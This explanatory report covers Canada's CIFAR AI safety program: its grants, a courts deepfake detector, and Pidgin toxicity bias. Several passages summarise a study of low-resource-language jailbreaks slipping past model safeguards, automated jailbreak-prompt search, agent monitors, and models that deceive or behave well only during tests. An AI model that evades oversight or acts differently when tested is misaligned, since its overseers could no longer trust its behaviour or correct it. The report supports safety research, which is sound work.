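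Grossman wants a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". When fakes are rare, even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 recordings are fake, and that a tool catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings. It would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine recordings, so nearly three out of four flags would be wrong. A judge who saw only the word "fake" would not know this. A confidence score helps if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of items scored at 80% really are fake. When the signs are weak, the tool should give no verdict and leave the judge to rely on witnesses and other evidence.

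A false positive, where the tool marks a genuine item as fake, could do serious harm. In one of Grossman's examples, a parent in a custody dispute offers a recording of the other parent screaming at the children. If the recording is real and the tool flags it, the court may ignore the abuse and treat the honest parent as a forger. False positives would also help people who falsely claim that real evidence is fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that warns judges about this "deepfake defence" and cites an Ontario case in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A mistaken flag would have appeared to support those claims.

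A missed fake can be just as harmful, because it may help convict an innocent person. Neither people nor general-purpose AI models are reliable at catching fakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested both on 200 real images of legal evidence and 1,200 synthetic ones. People did slightly better than chance. The four AI models were excellent at recognizing real images but repeatedly missed sophisticated fakes. A model that labels most images as real will rarely cast doubt on an honest litigant's evidence, but its label does little to show that an image is genuine.

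The network is nearly halfway through its two years and has a working system, which combines the judgments of several detection algorithms as votes. Loriggio (2026), in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*, reports that Grossman has tried it on two real cases, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. She said it was proving hard to match the tool's laboratory performance in the real world. Two cases are too few to judge it by, and an inconclusive result is better than a confident wrong one. But a tool that usually can't decide would be of little use to a court, and courts may need one soon. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes and more false claims that real evidence is fake.

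### Benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin

The other network, Mitigating Dialect Bias, works on Nigerian Pidgin English, which has more than 140 million speakers, mostly in West Africa. Its directors are Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University in Toronto and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University in Ontario. Three of the other four members work at Nigerian universities.

The network is concerned that AI systems mistake ordinary Pidgin for abuse. A toxicity filter, trained on examples that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, gives each text a score and blocks it if the score is too high. If nearly all the examples are in standard English, the filter has little basis for scoring Pidgin. Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025) explains that "I wan chop. Come chop." is a friendly invitation to a meal in Pidgin. A filter trained on few examples of "chop" meaning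 "eat" will tend to score the sentence by the standard English meaning, to cut, often with an axe, and may mark it as a threat. Unfamiliar spelling can also raise the score if it was more common in the abusive examples than in the harmless ones.

Raising the threshold for blocking would spare more Pidgin speakers but also let through more real abuse in standard English. Training and testing the filter on Pidgin is a better remedy. Ogbuokiri warns that without this, speakers could lose their accounts or access to services such as medical chatbots.

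There is also evidence that models fail to block harmful content. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most refused less often in Yoruba and Pidgin than in English, and more of the attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. In Pidgin, cultural stereotypes were the harmful content most likely to get past the models' safeguards. Pidgin speakers may therefore have harmless messages blocked while getting less protection from harmful ones.

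A good benchmark, or standard test set, would need to measure both errors, so it would include harmless Pidgin that a model should leave alone and harmful Pidgin that it should catch. An auditor could also give a model the same message in Pidgin and in standard English and compare the scores. The network plans to release benchmarks of bias and safety, and tools for auditing models and reducing bias. People in Nigeria will help check the data and the models, which matters because a researcher who doesn't speak Pidgin can't reliably tell an insult from a joke.

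The network has not announced a finished benchmark, and its grant has about a year left. In September 2026 its directors were still calling for one. Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari (2026), in *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South*, wrote that the extent of AI bias against African English dialects "remains unknown", and asked Canada to support benchmarks that could measure it.

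## The Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program and its grants

CAISI, which pays for both networks, launched in November 2024, after Britain and the United States set up similar bodies. The federal government had promised $50 million for AI safety that April. CAISI funds research and informs policy, but Lowey (2025) points out in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that it has no regulatory authority. It can't require a company to submit a model for testing or to delay a release. A federal bill that set out principles for AI development died two months after the launch, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament.

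### What the government keeps and what CIFAR runs

ISED leads the institute. The National Research Council, the government's own research agency, runs a program on subjects the government chooses, such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR runs a separate $27 million research program (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). That leaves $23 million of the original $50 million for everything else. CIFAR's agreement with ISED runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, according to ISED's record.

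Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, co-direct CIFAR's program. Both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A research council of nine other members advises them. These nine come from the three national AI institutes, the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR.

CIFAR calls the program independent, mainly because CIFAR, rather than the government, steers the research. Papernot and Régis also said that the results would generally be public and open source. The program still depends on ISED for its money, and a government agency is represented on the council. ISED's agreement lists expected results, including new knowledge, collaboration between institutions, resources for policymakers and the retention of skilled researchers. A research funder can reasonably promise these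 results, but none of them measures whether AI systems become safer.

The program is less independent of the researchers it funds. CIFAR took its first priorities from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio led, and then gave Bengio one of its first ten grants. All ten teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and Bengio would be a strong candidate for almost any AI safety grant. But CIFAR did not state in its announcement how many applicants there were or how the council handled conflicts of interest.

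### The grants so far

CIFAR has announced 24 projects in four rounds.

| Round | Announced | Projects | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects | June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 for one year | $1 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 for one year | $660,000 |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects | March 2026 | 8 | about $125,000 or more on average | over $1 million |

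The total is about $4.1 million, or 15% of the $27 million. CIFAR does not seem to have announced any awards since March, and nearly half of the agreement's term has passed. Some of the remaining money will go to running the program and to other activities, but CIFAR would have used almost $13 million by now if it had spent at an even pace. Holding money back makes some sense because the field changes quickly and the best projects of 2028 may be hard to imagine today, but it also means that most of the research will start late.

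CIFAR's share is slightly less than the full $4.1 million, because the International Development Research Centre shares the cost of the Nigerian Pidgin network. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports $2.4 million for the twelve projects of 2025. That figure equals the full value of the ten Catalyst Projects and both networks, so it probably includes the centre's share.

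Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*, reported that CIFAR had first planned for no more than six Catalyst Projects. It chose ten, and each can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, which would use most of $100,000. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes a wide range of work. Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn are building CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference, and they plan to distribute it through civil society groups. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for prompts that get past a language model's safeguards.

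The Alignment Project is an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, with money and other support from governments, foundations and companies, including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It had more than £15 million to award when it opened in 2025, according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). This was about $27 million, roughly CIFAR's whole safety budget. The fund offered up to £1 million per project, or $1.8 million according to the Government of Canada (2025), so the four Canadian awards are small by its standards. Researchers it funds also get computing resources and expert support.

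Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR can extend these four grants for a second year. CIFAR committed up to $1 million, and the first year costs $660,000. The remaining $340,000 would pay for a full second year for only two of the four grants.

The latest round of grants went to sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists projects on political persuasion by chatbots, Indigenous control of data, and the certification of AI for professional work. Only two of the eight teams include a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so CIFAR has begun to fund people outside the group it already supported.

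### Sampling explanations

Bengio's Catalyst Project looks for the hidden reasons behind what a language model writes. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a food supplement is safe. The answer may rest on good evidence, on a learned habit of agreeing with users, or on a claim that was common in the training text. If $x$ is the answer and $z$ is one possible explanation, the probability of that explanation is

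$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(x \mid z')\,P(z')}$$

Here $P(z)$ is how plausible the explanation is before anyone sees the answer, and $P(x \mid z)$ is how likely the answer would be if the explanation were true. A model can estimate the numerator for any single explanation, but the denominator sums over every possible explanation, and there are far too many to list.

A generative flow network, the method Bengio is using, avoids computing the sum. It builds an explanation piece by piece, and training adjusts the odds of each next piece until the network produces finished explanations in proportion to their scores (in this case, the top line of the formula). The process resembles water running from a single source through branching pipes, with training balancing the flow at every junction so that each outlet gets a share proportional to its score.

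By contrast, a model trained to find the highest score tends to produce the same answer repeatedly. If the three explanations for the chatbot's advice score 5, 3 and 2, a flow network returns them about 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A monitor that received only the first explanation would miss the 30% chance that the chatbot was just agreeing with the user. Bengio's eventual aim is a monitor for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

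But the samples can only be as good as the scores. If the scoring model gives a reassuring explanation too high a score, the flow network will return that explanation too often. A plausible explanation may also fail to describe what caused the answer.

### Measuring failures too rare to see

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has one of the alignment grants. Her project is about failures so uncommon that ordinary testing never turns them up. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible, at 95% confidence:

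$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. Such rates matter because a model that answers 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million still fails 100 times a day.

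Jiang plans to use statistical tools for rare events that are standard in other fields but uncommon in testing language models. CIFAR's description doesn't name the tools, but one well-known approach is to test heavily where failures are concentrated and then correct for how rare those cases are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, and one such attempt in 100 succeeds. The overall failure rate is one in a million, but testing 1,000 such attempts would produce about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate.

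The estimate depends on testers knowing where to look. It would miss failures among requests that nobody thought risky, and attackers search for exactly those requests. Such an estimate is therefore more convincing for ordinary use than for a determined attack.

### Voting on how a model should behave

Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, but this doesn't record how strong the preference is. Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo, with Rohit Lamba of Cornell University, are working on ways to take that strength into account. One technique is quadratic voting, in which each person gets a budget of credits and casting $n$ votes on a question uses $n^2$ credits. A person with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four.

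Each extra vote takes more credits than the last: one for the first, three for the second and five for the third. People therefore buy more votes the more they care. Suppose a group is deciding whether a chatbot should joke about death. Six people mildly in favour cast one vote each, while two recently bereaved people cast four votes each against, using 16 credits apiece. The group rejects the jokes by eight votes to six, although a simple majority vote would have allowed them.

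Quadratic voting is easy to cheat if one person can pose as several. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten fake accounts can cast one vote each for a total of ten credits. Real people can do something similar by trading votes. The project also studies such strategic behavior, which matters at least as much as the voting rule because software can now open and run accounts very cheaply.

### Results and the study of 11 models

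The first Catalyst Projects should have ended around the middle of 2026. CIFAR does not seem to have published a summary of their findings, though the projects may have produced individual papers. CIFAR's review of 2025 gives totals for the program (more than 55 experts, 12 projects, $2.4 million) and describes what some of the projects are building. The review came out only seven months after the first grants, which was probably too early to report much more. The trials of the courts tool are among the few concrete results so far, and they were inconclusive.

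The same review highlights a study in which the Vector Institute tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Davidson includes it among the projects awarded in 2025, but it is not one of the ten Catalyst Projects or two networks counted in the year's total. Mila's AI Safety Studio, which works on the risks of companion chatbots, is not one of them either. CIFAR does not say who paid for the study or the studio. The institutes have other funding, including other federal money distributed through CIFAR, so Vector may well have paid for its own study, which makes it poor evidence of what the $2.4 million achieved.

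### Present harms or long-term risks

CIFAR originally said that the program would address both short- and long-term risks from the most advanced AI systems. In February 2025, Papernot and Régis said in a webinar that they would start with known and emerging harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation, discrimination and loss of privacy. They would not initially focus on the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival.

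Their case was largely about adoption. Régis argued that people won't use AI they consider unsafe, and that unexpected safety problems would set back its use. Papernot pointed to evidence that existing privacy technology can't adequately protect health data from general-purpose AI, a serious problem for a country with public health care. They also wanted research that would soon help policymakers and Canadian companies. They excluded AI's environmental effects to keep a small budget focused on safety.

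Others think the more extreme risks are too close for research on them to wait. Bengio's safety report, published two weeks before the webinar, warned that AI agents could do things they shouldn't or be hijacked, and that better reasoning could help malicious people find security flaws or develop diseases. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Sam Ramadori, who runs Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, said that safety is getting worse as models get smarter, and mentioned attacks on electricity grids and the use of biological weapons. If he is right, a funder that waits for a danger to become well established will start too late, because even a one-year grant takes time to award and longer to produce anything useful.

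The directors' approach lets researchers check their progress. They can count the deepfakes a detector misses, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to test a safeguard against. Experts also disagree about how serious the long-term risks are, as Bengio's report acknowledged. These are good reasons to fund some work on present harms, but weaker reasons to exclude research on advanced AI, since some of it is inexpensive and can start with today's models.

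Much of the research applies to both ordinary errors and deception. Jiang's methods, for example, could measure how often a model recommends a dangerous drug dose or evades human oversight. The choice between the two matters more for research on deception, because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass every check designed for ordinary errors. Linglong Kong, also at the University of Alberta, has an alignment grant to study whether further training can reliably correct a model that becomes deceptive after release, or whether developers need stronger safeguards.

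CIFAR never followed the narrower priority strictly. The first ten grants included Bengio's work on monitoring agents and a project by Gillian Hadfield that uses debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms. The four later alignment grants account for about 16% of the money awarded. The sociotechnical round that followed was larger and dealt mostly with persuasion, trust and governance. The program has therefore broadened without making long-term risk its main concern.

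In June 2026, "AI for All" promised CAISI another $50 million to track risks, do technical research and evaluate models. ISED doesn't say whether CIFAR will get any of it. *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes a heated global debate set off in September by warnings about AI's threat to humanity. The heads of several large AI companies called for action, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of the most advanced models that month. In October, Canada and Britain agreed to share more information about these models and to explore staff exchanges and joint testing, according to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), which names CAISI and its British counterpart but not CIFAR.

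### The much larger grant to LawZero

On 16 September 2026 the federal government announced $150 million for LawZero, and Germany added 100 million euros (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) describes the combined contributions as "up to" $300 million, so the final amount could be lower. Canada's full share would be more than five times CIFAR's entire safety budget and about 37 times what CIFAR has awarded so far.

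LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions. Scientist AI will have no memory or goals of its own, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Bengio's $100,000 Catalyst Project has much the same purpose, but there is little reason to credit CIFAR's grant with attracting the larger sum, because LawZero launched in the same month that CIFAR announced the grant and reportedly raised an initial US$30 million from donors.

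Part of the difference in scale comes from the cost of the work. LawZero will spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). A grant that pays two postdoctoral researchers for a year is enough to test an idea on a small scale, but not to train a large model. Papernot said in 2025 that the government's $2 billion for computing was only "keeping us afloat".

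It is risky for Canada to commit so much of its AI safety money to one team, LawZero, and one design, Scientist AI. CIFAR's 24 projects are small, so several can fail without much loss. Even if Scientist AI works as planned, governments will need researchers outside LawZero to check how often it misses a dangerous action. Jiang's project is meant to measure this kind of rare failure, and her grant for the year is about 0.1% of what Canada has promised LawZero.
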